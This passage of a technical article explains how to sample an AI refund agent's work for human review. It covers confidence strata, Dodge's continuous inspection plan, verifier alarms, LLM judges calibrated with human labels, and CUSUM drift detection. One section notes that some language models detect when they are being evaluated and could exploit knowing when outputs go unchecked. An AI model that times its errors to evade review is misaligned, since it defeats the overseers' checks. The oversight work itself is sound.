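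Suppose supervisors read 100 uncertain refunds and find 13 errors, then read 200 confident ones and find 2. Pooling them gives 15 errors in 300, or 5%, which overstates the error rate because uncertain cases make up a third of the reviews but only a tenth of all refunds. Weighting each group by its share of refunds gives 0.1 × 13% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.2%. The variance of this estimate is 0.0000103 from the uncertain group plus 0.0000394 from the confident one. The standard error is therefore 0.70 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 3.6%. The interval is rough because it depends heavily on the two errors among confident cases.

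For this to work, grouping cases by the agent's confidence only has to produce groups with different error rates. The confidence itself can be inaccurate. Choi and colleagues found that all eight models they tested on questions with images were overconfident on average. If the groups turn out to have the same error rate, the estimate is still unbiased, but the retailer gains no precision.

Precision depends on how the supervisors divide their 300 reviews.

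| Method | Uncertain cases | Confident cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | About 30 | About 270 | 0.83 points |
| In proportion to size | 30 | 270 | 0.81 points |
| Neyman allocation | 82 | 218 | 0.70 points |
| Mostly uncertain cases | 290 | 10 | 2.8 points |

Neyman allocation sets the number of reviews in each stratum in proportion to Nₕ × Sₕ, the stratum's size times the standard deviation of its outcomes, so larger and less predictable strata get more reviews. It requires a rough estimate of each stratum's error rate beforehand, which the trial can supply. Putting nearly all the reviews into uncertain cases gives a much worse estimate of the overall error rate than choosing cases without regard to confidence.

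A finer method gives each case its own chance of selection, which is higher when the agent seems more likely to be wrong. Each error found then counts as one divided by that chance. This can distort the estimate when the agent is very sure but wrong. If a supervisor drew such an error with a one-in-1,000 chance of selection, it would count as 1,000 errors and raise the estimated error rate by ten percentage points in a pool of 10,000 cases. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) addresses this with a selection rule designed to do no worse than uniform sampling. A cruder precaution is to set a minimum chance for every case. With a minimum of 1%, no single error could add more than one percentage point. Varying the chance by case may not be worth the added complexity, since *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) found that one such method beat a proportional stratified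 sample for only four of 19 systems.

### Dodge's plan for moving between full review and sampling

A monthly sample still leaves someone to decide when to raise or lower the amount of review. In 1943 Harold Dodge, one of the founders of statistical quality control, published a plan for factories that makes the change automatic. It has three steps:

1. Inspect every item until i in a row are free of errors.
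2. Then inspect only a fraction f, chosen at random.
3. On finding an error, return at once to inspecting everything.

Utah's prescribing pilots step down from full review according to patient numbers. Dodge's plan also has a way back up.

The formulas, as Hryniewicz (2011) sets them out in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, follow from how long each phase lasts. If a share p of items is defective, full inspection lasts u = (1 − (1 − p)ⁱ) ÷ (p(1 − p)ⁱ) items on average, and sampling lasts v = 1/(fp) items before an inspector finds an error. Inspectors read all u items and a fraction f of the v items. The average fraction inspected is therefore

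F = (u + fv) ÷ (u + v) = f ÷ (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ),

and the errors that remain after inspectors correct the ones they find are p(1 − F), as a share of all items.

With i = 100 and f = 10%, applied to the retailer's 435 unapproved returns a day, the plan works out as follows.

| Agent's error rate | Share inspected | Errors remaining | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | 0.42% | 3.4 |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% | 5.1 |
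| 2% | 46% | 1.09% | 9.9 |
| 3% | 70% | 0.90% | 15.2 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% | 20.6 |

The error rate remaining after review peaks at 1.09%, when the agent's own rate is about 2.1%. A worse agent triggers so much inspection that fewer of its errors get through. The plan's main advantage is that the retailer can set this ceiling in advance without knowing how good the agent is. Its drawback is an unpredictable workload. At a 5% error rate, reviewers would read about 3,360 returns on average before reaching 100 clean ones in a row, or nearly eight days of full review. Even at 2.2%, the plan needs 11 hours of review a day, far more than the retailer has.

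Hryniewicz calls the return to full inspection after a single error the plan's weakest point. Dodge and Torrey's 1951 variant continues sampling after one error and returns to full inspection only if another occurs within the next k inspected items. With k = 100 and the other settings unchanged, inspection falls from 23% to 16% of cases at a 1% error rate, and from 95% to 90% at a 5% rate. The remaining error rate rises to 0.84% and 0.48%, respectively.

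### Where agents break the plan's assumptions

Dodge assumed a process in "statistical control". *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman) defines this as a constant chance of a defect, with each item independent of the others. But agents' errors often come in groups. A misread policy affects every similar request, and an update can suddenly change the error rate.

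The plan still offers a guarantee without that assumption, as Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, but a much weaker one. The worst case is a process that produces no errors during full inspection and nothing but errors during sampling. After 100 clean items, ten bad ones arrive on average before an inspector draws one, and nine of those ten get through. The ceiling is then

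(1/f − 1) ÷ (1/f + i) = 9/110 = 8.2%,

instead of 1.09%. Hryniewicz describes the critics' objection that this would take an "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector. For a machine making valves that is a fair complaint. It is less reassuring for language models, some of which have detected when they were being evaluated. Customers looking for a weakness could come closer to the worst case too, if they can tell when refunds go out without a check. The retailer should therefore keep the current phase hidden from both.

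The plan also depends on inspectors catching every error in the cases they inspect. Suppose they catch only 80% of those errors and the agent's true error rate is 5%. They record a rate of 4%, so they return to sampling sooner and inspect 87% of cases instead of 95%. Between the cases they skip and the errors they miss, 1.5% of all cases still contain an error, six times the 0.25% in the table.

Finally, inspectors must correct each error when they find it and return to full inspection immediately. Both conditions fail if the refund has already left the bank, or if supervisors read the day's sample at 5 p.m., because hundreds more refunds may have gone out since the first error. The retailer can get closer to Dodge's conditions by holding each sampled refund until someone reads it and having the software require approval for all later refunds as soon as a supervisor records an error.

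The formulas describe long runs. Mayureesawan simulated production lines of 200 to 15,000 items and found the formulas to be very good approximations from 2,000 items upwards. The retailer reaches 2,000 items in five days, but an agent that reviews 20 contracts a day would need 100 days.

### Picking out a run that is going wrong

Reviewing a sample of finished work comes too late to correct a run in progress. Some organisations therefore use a verifier, a model that scores each step of an agent's run, and call a person when a score crosses a set threshold. A threshold that rarely causes a false alarm at any one step can still cause one in most long runs. If a sound run has an independent 5% chance of triggering an alarm at each step, it has a 64% chance of triggering at least one in 20 steps.

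Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, turn verifier scores into an alarm with a controlled rate of false alarms over the whole run. They start from past runs that people or an answer key have labelled as successful or failed. On one part of these data they estimate, for every step t,

Mₜ = p₀(S₁, …, Sₜ) ÷ p₁(S₁, …, Sₜ),

which is how much likelier the scores so far are in a failing run (p₀) than in a successful one (p₁). On the other part, they record the highest value of M that each successful run ever reached and set the threshold near the top of those values. In a live run, M is recalculated after each step, and an alarm follows if it crosses the threshold.

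If the researchers knew p₀ and p₁ exactly, M would be an e-process, a running measure of evidence that anyone can check after every observation without raising the chance of a false alarm above a set limit. A fixed threshold of 20 would then be enough for a 5% limit. Because they have to estimate both values, they take the threshold from past runs instead. With their settings, a 10% limit requires at least 49 successful runs, and they found that a few hundred labelled runs worked well.

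The researchers tested the method on six sets of mathematics and general-knowledge questions, using three agents. On one set, HotpotQA, they allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 40%. Their method flagged 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Using the verifier's raw scores caught slightly more failures, 84%, but flagged 60% of successful runs. On a set of mathematics problems, with a 30% false-alarm limit for all methods, theirs also halted failing runs earlier, after 5.5 steps on average compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives.

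A method with a 31% false-alarm rate may still save a business money. If those rates held for the retailer's 435 unapproved returns, supervisors would check about 140 a day, and seven or eight of those would be wrong. The checks would cost about €167 and prevent about €298 of losses, at €40 per error. Reading all 435 would cost €522 and prevent €383. However, nobody has tested the method on refunds, and the checks would take seven hours a day, which is more than this retailer's budget allows.

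The guarantee limits false alarms, not missed failures, although Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user can swap the two and limit misses instead. Limiting misses will often be the better choice for human oversight. Either guarantee holds only while new runs resemble the labelled ones, so a new model or verifier requires new labels. Supervisors also still need to read some of the unflagged runs, because the flagged ones, like the cases an agent marks as uncertain, are not a random sample.

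### A share of outputs or a number of reviews

The statistical precision of standing review depends almost entirely on the number of reviews, but the rules often specify a percentage, such as Doctronic's 5% to 10% of renewals a month.

| Cases a month | Reviews at 5% | Upper limit if no errors | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 5.8% | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.6% | 25 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.06% | 250 |

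A fixed 300 reviews would take 15 hours and give a limit of about 1% in every row. The percentage rule gives a small service too little information and may require more reviews than a large one needs.

A fixed number per stratum is the better rule for estimating an error rate, but the wrong one for preventing harm. If the retailer's business grew tenfold, 15 approvals a day would cover only a tenth of the refunds above €200, even though the limit was meant to cover all of them.

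Practitioners' advice is closer to a fixed number of traces, or complete session records. *AI Evals*, a guide based on questions from a course for more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, recommends reading at least 100 new traces in each review cycle, which typically lasts two to four weeks. Between these reviews, it suggests reading 10 to 20 traces a week, focusing on outliers such as very long conversations. New systems need weekly analysis until their failures settle into a pattern, and mature systems may need it only monthly.

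Reviewing 100 traces is a sensible way to discover common problems. If they are a random sample, they have a 95% chance of including at least one example of any failure that affects 3% of cases. But they are weak evidence that an agent is safe to leave unsupervised, since even finding no failures would only just meet the retailer's 3% limit. The weekly outliers don't strengthen that evidence, because they aren't a random sample.

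The guide recommends keeping some random traces in every batch and lists what the other methods miss. A classifier favours the kinds of problems it can already detect, and user feedback leaves out whatever users don't report. The gap in user feedback matters for the retailer because customers who receive money they weren't owed seldom complain.

### Failures too rare for a sample to find

Suppose the agent includes another customer's address in its reply in one case in 1,000. The chance that 1,000 random reviews contain no such case is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. At 13 reviews a day, those reviews take 77 working days, during which the agent discloses more than 30 addresses. Reaching a 95% chance of finding at least one such case takes 2,995 reviews, or ten months. Estimating the rate to within about half its value would take about 16,000 reviews and 800 hours.

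Stratifying by confidence won't help much if the agent is as sure of these replies as of any other. It is better to look for a trace that the failure leaves. *AI Evals* suggests signals such as a particular sequence of tool calls, repeated attempts or a known pattern in the input. Here the agent must have opened a second customer's record. If that happens in 1% of cases, and they contain 80% of the disclosures, then 8% of those cases are failures, and a random sample of 36 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

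The search works only for a failure somebody has thought of. It also misses 20% of disclosures, which occur in about one in 5,000 of the remaining 99% of cases, so the monthly sample will almost never find them. For a failure this harmful, the retailer does better to give the agent access only to the record of the customer it is serving.

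## Using an automated judge to reduce the number of human reviews

The retailer's supervisors read 300 of about 10,000 ordinary returns a month. An automated judge could score all 10,000 overnight. The judge makes mistakes too, so the retailer can't take the true error rate directly from its scores. But if supervisors also review a random sample of the cases it scored, the retailer can estimate the judge's errors and correct for them. Whether supervisors can then read fewer than 300 depends on how well the judge separates right decisions from wrong ones and on the formula that combines its scores with theirs.

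### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose a judge accepts or rejects each of an agent's decisions. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of right decisions it accepts. Its false-positive rate, α, is the share of wrong decisions it accepts. If the agent is right in a share θ of cases, the judge's acceptance rate q combines the two:

q = sθ + α(1 − θ).

Subtracting α from both sides gives q − α = (s − α)θ, so

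θ = (q − α) ÷ (s − α).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening tests. If a judge accepts 95% of right decisions (its sensitivity) and 30% of wrong ones (its false-positive rate), and it accepts 92% of an agent's decisions overall, the agent's corrected accuracy is (0.92 − 0.30) ÷ (0.95 − 0.30), or about 95.4%. About 4.6% of the agent's decisions are therefore wrong, although the judge rejects 8%. In 10,000 decisions, the judge would reject about 480 right decisions and 320 wrong ones, and accept another 140 wrong ones.

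*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) shows that the raw acceptance rate overstates the accuracy of poor agents and understates that of good ones. For this judge, the switch happens at an accuracy of about 86%. The acceptance rate also understates changes in accuracy. If the agent's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, the acceptance rate would fall by only 6.5.

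The correction needs accurate values of s and α. If the judge's sensitivity were really 0.97, the same 92% acceptance rate would mean that 7.5% of decisions were wrong, and at 0.93 it would mean 1.6%. Choi and colleagues give the approximate variance when the judge scores M cases and people have labelled n₁ right decisions and n₀ wrong ones:

Var(θ̂) ≈ [q(1 − q)/M + θ²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²α(1 − α)/n₀] ÷ (s − α)².

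Collecting more judge scores shrinks only the first term, because the other two depend on how many cases people label. Dividing by (s − α)² magnifies all three terms, so halving the gap between s and α roughly doubles the standard error. The table shows the effect for an agent that is right 95.4% of the time, with 10,000 judge scores, a sensitivity of 0.95 and 300 randomly chosen human reviews.

| False-positive rate | s − α | Judge's agreement with people | Standard error of corrected accuracy |
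|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 95% | 1.4 points |
| 30% | 0.65 | 94% | 2.1 points |
| 60% | 0.35 | 92% | 4.0 points |
| 80% | 0.15 | 92% | 9.0 points |

If the reviewers ignored the judge and reported the share of right decisions among the 300 they reviewed, the standard error would be 1.2 points. The judge therefore makes the estimate worse in every row.

### How often a judge saved human labels

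Choi and colleagues tested whether real judges do better. They used 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and 1,000 from MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images. Both come with answer keys, so the researchers could simulate human review by revealing the correct answers for only a sample of questions, then compare the resulting estimate with a model's true score.

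The researchers began with audits that used no judge. GPT-5.5 answered 80.54% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. They sorted its answers into strata by stated confidence, drew 200 to check, and repeated the draw 5,000 times. Dividing the 200 checks equally among the strata gave a typical error (root mean square) of 4.56 percentage points in the estimate. Dividing them in proportion to each stratum's size reduced the error to 2.46 points. Neyman allocation, calculated from the true error rates, reduced it only slightly further, to 2.41.

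A simple random sample of 200 would have had a standard error of about 2.8 points. Equal division was therefore less precise than ignoring confidence, because most answers fell into a few large strata and equal division used too many labels on the small ones. 200 labels gave the same precision as a simple random sample of about 75 under equal division and about 260 under proportional division.

For the judge tests, eight models each judged the answers of the other seven, which made 56 pairs and more than 413,000 judgments on MMLU-Pro. For each pair, the researchers divided the number of labels that direct random review would need by the number needed to calibrate the judge to the same precision. With unlimited judge scores, that ratio is

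θ(1 − θ)(s − α)² ÷ [θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(α(1 − α))]².

A ratio above 1 means that using the judge takes fewer human labels than checking answers directly. Only 6 of the 56 judge-model pairs on MMLU-Pro exceeded 1, and none did on MMMU-Pro. The best result, 1.45, came from GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, and would cut human labels by 31%. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but the ratio was 0.25, so calibrating it would take four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly.

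Even these ratios are optimistic, because they assume that people label an ideal mix of right and wrong answers and leave out the work of finding enough wrong ones. The researchers also calculated how much a human label must cost for the judge's savings to cover its running costs. For the six successful pairs, this break-even price ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 per label, and for four of them it was $0.80 or less. For the other 50 pairs, the judge would not cover its running costs at any label price.

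### Why high agreement can save nothing

A judge that accepted every ordinary return would agree with the retailer's supervisors 97.8% of the time, since only 2.2% of those returns are wrong, but it would be useless because it would catch no errors. A judge that rejected 2.2% of returns at random would be harder to spot, because its acceptance rate would match the agent's accuracy exactly and it would agree with supervisors on 95.7% of cases. Yet the returns it rejected would be no more likely to be wrong than the rest. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can be unbiased and still have no value at any agreement rate from 50% to just below 100%.

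High agreement with human labels can also hide an important bias. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) constructed data in which new writing instructions improved an AI interview coach's feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but made it shorter. The simulated judge favoured longer text and scored the new version 0.08 points lower than the original, although its agreement with human labels was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

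What determines the saving is the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, written ρ², or R² when estimated from data. For verdicts of accept or reject,

ρ² = θ(1 − θ)(s − α)² ÷ [q(1 − q)].

ρ² is 0 when the judge's verdicts have no relation to people's and 1 when they match perfectly. Dorner and colleagues prove that, with random sampling, no unbiased method can use the judge to make n human labels worth more than n ÷ (1 − ρ²) labels. They also prove that if the judge agrees with people no more often than the agent is right, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double the value of the labels. For the retailer's ordinary returns, a judge would have to agree with supervisors more than 97.8% of the time to beat that limit. The researchers note that this is possible when work is much easier to check than to do, because a judge can then be more accurate than the agent.

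The same judge also becomes less useful as the agent improves. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 931 runs by agents operating phone apps. People had labelled 53% of the runs successful, and the best judge matched their labels 90.9% of the time. If its mistakes were equally common on successful and failed runs, ρ² would be about 0.67. With the same error rates on the retailer's returns, ρ² would be only about 0.15, because the judge would wrongly reject about 890 correct decisions a month while catching 200 wrong ones. An agent that has passed its trial makes few errors, so a judge saves the least review when an organisation most wants to reduce it.

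### Kim's formula for the number of human reviews

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a two-stage design that keeps human ratings as the quantity to be estimated. In the first stage the judge scores all N cases. In the second, people review n of them, and the organisation sets each case's probability of selection, πᵢ, in advance. For an average rating, such as the share of decisions that are right, the estimator is

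θ̂ = (1/N) Σ [m(Xᵢ) + (δᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ))].

Xᵢ is the judge's score for case i, and m(Xᵢ) is the human rating predicted from that score. Yᵢ is the actual human rating, and δᵢ is 1 if a person reviewed the case and 0 otherwise. The calculation starts with the predicted rating for every case. For each reviewed case, it adds the difference between the human rating and the prediction, scaled up to account for the cases nobody reviewed. If people review one case in 50, each difference is multiplied by 50.

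Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it remains valid if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are right. The organisation knows the selection probabilities because it sets them, so a poor judge can make the estimate less precise but can't bias it.

To plan a study, let n* be the number of human reviews that would give the desired precision without a judge. If every case has the same chance of selection, π = n/N, and σ² is the variance of the human ratings, then

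σ²/n* ≈ (1/N) [σ² + ((1 − π)/π) σ²(1 − R²)].

The first term in the brackets is the variance if people reviewed all N cases. The second is the penalty for leaving most of them to the judge. Cancelling σ² and solving for n gives

n = N(1 − R²) ÷ (N/n* − R²).

In Kim's example, n* is 200 and R² is 0.70. With 2,000 judge scores, n is 600 ÷ 9.3 = 64.5, so 65 human reviews with the judge are as precise as 200 without it. The table applies the formula to other numbers of judge scores.

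| Cases scored by the judge | Human reviews needed to match 200 |
|---|---|
| 200 | 200 |
| 400 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 70 |
| 2,000 | 65 |
| 10,000 | 61 |
| No limit | 60 |

The number of human reviews needed never falls below n*(1 − R²), here 200 × 0.30 = 60, however many cases the judge scores. Scoring more cases gives a more precise estimate of how often the judge accepts the agent's work, but only human reviews can measure how often people would disagree with the judge. Going from 2,000 scores to 10,000 saves four reviews. At the retailer's €1.20 per review, that is €4.80, so the extra 8,000 scores would save money only if they cost less than €0.0006 each. With an R² of 0.1, the minimum would be 180 reviews, so the judge could save at most a tenth of the 200 reviews.

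The value of 0.70 is an illustrative assumption. Kim also shows that people can review fewer cases in strata where the judge predicts their ratings well. In the examples, this saved at most 12.9% of reviews compared with a single review rate for all cases, and only about 2% when the strata differed moderately.

### Prediction-powered inference and why the two papers differ

Kim's estimator belongs to a family of methods called prediction-powered inference, or PPI. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes PPI as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. For the share of right decisions, the general form is

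θ̂ = ȳ + λ(q_rest − q_sample),

where ȳ is the share that people found right in their sample. The other two quantities are the judge's acceptance rates for the unreviewed cases and for the sample, and λ sets how much weight to give the judge.

Suppose reviewers find 284 of 300 decisions right, or 94.7%. The judge accepted 90% of those 300 but 92% of the unreviewed cases, which suggests that the sample was slightly harder than the rest. PPI corrects for this by adding the 2-point difference, multiplied by a weight λ, to the reviewers' figure. The original version fixes λ at 1, which relies too heavily on the judge in the first example and gives a standard error of 1.4 points, worse than using no judge. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the λ that minimises the variance. For this judge it is about 0.38, so the estimate becomes 94.7% + 0.38 × 2 points, or about 95.4%, with a standard error of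 about 1.05 points.

This family of methods explains most of the conflict between Choi's results and Kim's. Choi and colleagues' correction uses human labels only to estimate the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate. Kim's estimator also uses the share of right decisions among those labels. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples Choi's correction has a higher variance than even the original PPI, unless the judge is perfect. They also show that, for accept-or-reject verdicts, PPI++ is as precise as an estimator of Kim's type.

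The difference is large. The next table shows how many human reviews would be needed without a judge to match the precision of 300 human reviews with one. The agent, judges and 300 reviews are the same as in the first table.

| False-positive rate | ρ² | Worth under the correction | Worth under PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.43 | 214 reviews | 514 reviews |
| 30% | 0.25 | 98 reviews | 397 reviews |
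| 60% | 0.09 | 28 reviews | 328 reviews |
| 80% | 0.02 | 5 reviews | 305 reviews |

The same comparison can be made for one of Choi's own judges, GPT-5.5 on MMMU-Pro. It accepted 84.4% of right answers and 40.2% of wrong ones, and its verdicts were correct 70% of the time, which implies a ρ² of about 0.20. Calibrating this judge for the correction would take about four times as many labels as direct review, whereas PPI++ could need up to 20% fewer. The finding that no pair on MMMU-Pro saved labels therefore applies only to the correction. A saving of up to 20% is still far below the two-thirds in Kim's example, because that example assumes a much better judge.

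In small samples, PPI++ can lose a modest advantage because it must estimate the weight from the same few labels. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on people's preferences between pairs of chatbots, with about 41 to 49 human-labeled comparisons per test. The 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide under the correction and 0.27 to 0.30 wide under PPI++. With the same number of human labels and no judge, the standard formula gives a width of about 0.24 to 0.26. The judges were weak and brought no visible gain at that sample size.

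One advantage of the correction, shown by Lee and colleagues, is that it stays unbiased when the labelled cases come from a different population than the cases being measured, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the agent's error rate on ordinary returns rises from 2.2% to 10% and supervisors have only last month's labels. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.30, its acceptance rate falls from 93.6% to 88.5%, and the correction correctly estimates the error rate at 10%. PPI++ with last month's labels would give an estimate of just over 3%, because it would give the judge's scores little weight.

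That proviso often fails. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the same judges graded two models' answers to the same MMLU-Pro questions. In biology, one judge, Mistral Large, had a gap between sensitivity and false-positive rate of 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Using one calibration for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The retailer would run the same risk if it kept the old values of s and α after the agent's model or the judge changed.

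PPI++ on fresh labels is therefore the better default for ongoing review. Supervisors should label a new random sample each month. They shouldn't choose cases based on earlier findings, because most PPI methods assume a fixed sampling plan, although adaptive versions exist.

### What a pilot has to measure

Before cutting reviews, the retailer needs to estimate R² from its own agent, judge and cases. If it estimated R² at 0.70 in a pilot but the true value were 0.40, Kim's 65 reviews and 2,000 scores would be equivalent to only 106 reviews instead of 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value of R² or checking how the answer changes across a plausible range.

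Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4. In simulations, using the judge at that level made human labels about as informative as one and a half times as many labels without it. Below about 0.2, the judge isn't worth using. Arawjo also recommends collecting at least 30 randomly chosen human labels and tuning the judge on separate cases. If developers adjust the judge's instructions until it agrees with those labelled cases, its errors will look rarer than they are.

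Thirty labels are too few to estimate the judge's false-positive rate when the agent rarely makes mistakes. At the retailer's 2.2% error rate, there is a 51% chance that 30 returns contain no errors, in which case the rate can't be estimated. A month's sample of 300 contains only six or seven errors. If the judge accepted two of seven, its estimated false-positive rate would be 29%, with a 95% interval from 8% to 64%. Estimating a rate of 30% to within ten percentage points takes about 81 errors, which means reading roughly 3,700 random returns, or a year of samples. Damage claims would supply 81 errors in six days, because supervisors already check all 50 a day and 30% are wrong, but the resulting estimate would apply only to damage claims.

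The pilot should also have a second person label some cases. In the phone-app study by Wang and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed on only 88.4% of runs before discussing their differences. Neither method can correct for errors that the human labelers miss.

Suppose the pilot confirms that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.30 on ordinary returns. R² is then 0.15, and Kim's formula gives 256 reviews a month instead of 300. Saving 44 reviews is worth about €53, so scoring 10,000 returns pays only if each score costs less than about half a cent. A judge that caught 80% of errors could reach an R² of 0.70 at this error rate only if it wrongly rejected no more than about two correct decisions in 1,000.

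The same judge would be worth far more as a filter. It would reject about 640 returns a month, including 154 actual errors. If the software held those refunds for a supervisor to review, the reviews would cost about €770 and prevent about €6,200 in losses, assuming supervisors caught every error. The reviews would take 1.4 hours a day on top of the present four. The judge would accept the other 66 errors, so supervisors would still need their random sample.

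## Detecting drift from sampled reviews

Supervisors also have to use the random sample they keep reading to detect when the agent has got worse. They see only a few errors a day, and the number varies by chance. If they react too readily, they get false alarms, which are signals of drift when nothing has changed. Waiting for more evidence lengthens the detection delay, which is the time or number of reviews between a real change and the alarm. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes the usual compromise, which is to minimize the average delay while keeping the average number of reviews before a false alarm above a chosen minimum.

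Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs a day and supervisors review 50 of them at random. The agent gets 2% of its outputs wrong until a change in its model raises the rate to 6%. The supervisors then find three errors a day on average instead of one.

### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

If supervisors compare each day's errors with the 2% baseline and raise an alarm whenever the difference is significant at the 5% level, the risk of a false alarm grows with each test and reaches 64% after 20 daily batches. If they instead retest all the reviews to date each day, false alarms come more slowly, because each day's data largely repeat the previous day's, but one is still certain eventually. In Li's experiments, a common variant that tests a rolling window of recent scores gave false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

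### Control charts

Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart to manufacturing about a century ago. The version for error rates, the p chart, plots the share of errors in each batch of n reviews and raises an alarm when it exceeds

p₀ + 3√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p₀ is the normal error rate. Three standard errors is the default in *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)*, a manual page for the SAS statistics software. With p₀ at 2% and n at 50, the limit is 7.9%, so four errors in a day raise an alarm.

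With only one error expected a day, the exact chance of four or more is 1.8%, so that limit gives a false alarm every 56 days on average. The interval would be about 740 days if daily error rates followed a normal curve, but they don't when the expected count is this small. The manual page also allows limits based on a chosen probability, which is safer for small counts. Raising the limit to five errors lengthens the average interval between false alarms to about 312 days, and the chart then takes 5.6 days on average to detect the rise to 6%.

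The chart uses only the current day's errors, so it can miss a sustained rise. Three errors a day for a week make 21 errors in 350 reviews, three times the expected number, yet no single day reaches the limit. This matters little when an agent fails badly. If the error rate jumped to 20%, the chart would have a 98% chance of raising an alarm on the first day. If the rate rose only to 4%, the alarm would take 20 days on average.

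### CUSUM

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running score W that carries evidence over from one review to the next:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ), starting from W₀ = 0.

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, give the weights for yes-or-no outcomes, which they use to monitor surgeons' complications. If p₁ is the error rate to be detected, then

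ℓ = ln(p₁/p₀) for an error, and ℓ = ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) for a correct output.

In the example, an error adds 1.10 to the score and a correct output subtracts 0.042, so about 26 correct outputs cancel one error. At a 2% error rate there are 49 correct outputs for every error, and the score keeps falling back to zero. At 6% there are fewer than 16, and the score climbs. The score never goes below zero, so a long period with few errors doesn't hide a later decline.

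The organisation chooses h by deciding how rare false alarms should be. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) gives a guarantee that the average number of observations before a false alarm is at least eʰ. Setting h to ln 10,000, or 9.21, therefore gives an average of at least 10,000 reviews before a false alarm, which is 200 days here.

The delay depends on how fast the score climbs after the change. Its average gain per review is

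D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)),

which is 0.06 × 1.099 − 0.94 × 0.0417 = 0.0267. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can tell two distributions apart. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, show that for rare false alarms the delay is approximately h/D. Detection therefore takes about 9.21 ÷ 0.0267 = 344 reviews, or seven days. About 6,900 outputs pass in that time, and around 413 of them are wrong, 275 more than at the old rate.

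The next table uses the same threshold but sets the weights for each new error rate.

| Error rate rises from 2% to | Reviews to detect | Days at 20 reviews a day | Days at 50 | Days at 200 | Extra errors before the alarm, at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4,158 | 208 | 83 | 21 | 832 |
| 4% | 1,161 | 58 | 23 | 5.8 | 464 |
| 6% | 344 | 17 | 6.9 | 1.7 | 275 |
| 10% | 109 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 175 |

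If every error does equal harm, a small rise in the error rate does more damage before anyone notices it than a large one. Reviewing more cases per day shortens the delay in days proportionally, but it also brings false alarms closer together. At 200 reviews a day, the 10,000 reviews between false alarms take only 50 days. Raising the threshold to ln 40,000 restores the 200-day interval and lengthens the delay only from 344 reviews to 396. The retailer from the earlier examples, with 13 random reviews a day, would need 26 days to detect a rise from 2% to 6%.

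Someone also has to choose p₁, and setting it too high risks missing smaller rises in the error rate. With weights set for 6%, the score tends to climb only when the error rate exceeds about 3.7%. If the rate settled at 3%, which is 1.5 times the baseline, the score would keep falling back. It is better to set p₁ to the lowest error rate that would justify intervening.

### How cautious the threshold is

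When false alarms are equally rare, CUSUM detects the rise in about 3.5 days and the five-error control chart in 5.6. CUSUM takes seven days at a threshold of 9.21. That threshold makes eʰ equal 10,000, but eʰ is only a lower bound on the average number of reviews between false alarms. By a standard approximation, the average in this example is more than 700,000. A threshold of about 4.9 would give an average of 10,000 and detect the rise in about 160 reviews, just over three days. Cordier and colleagues set their limits by simulation, which avoids the loose bound.

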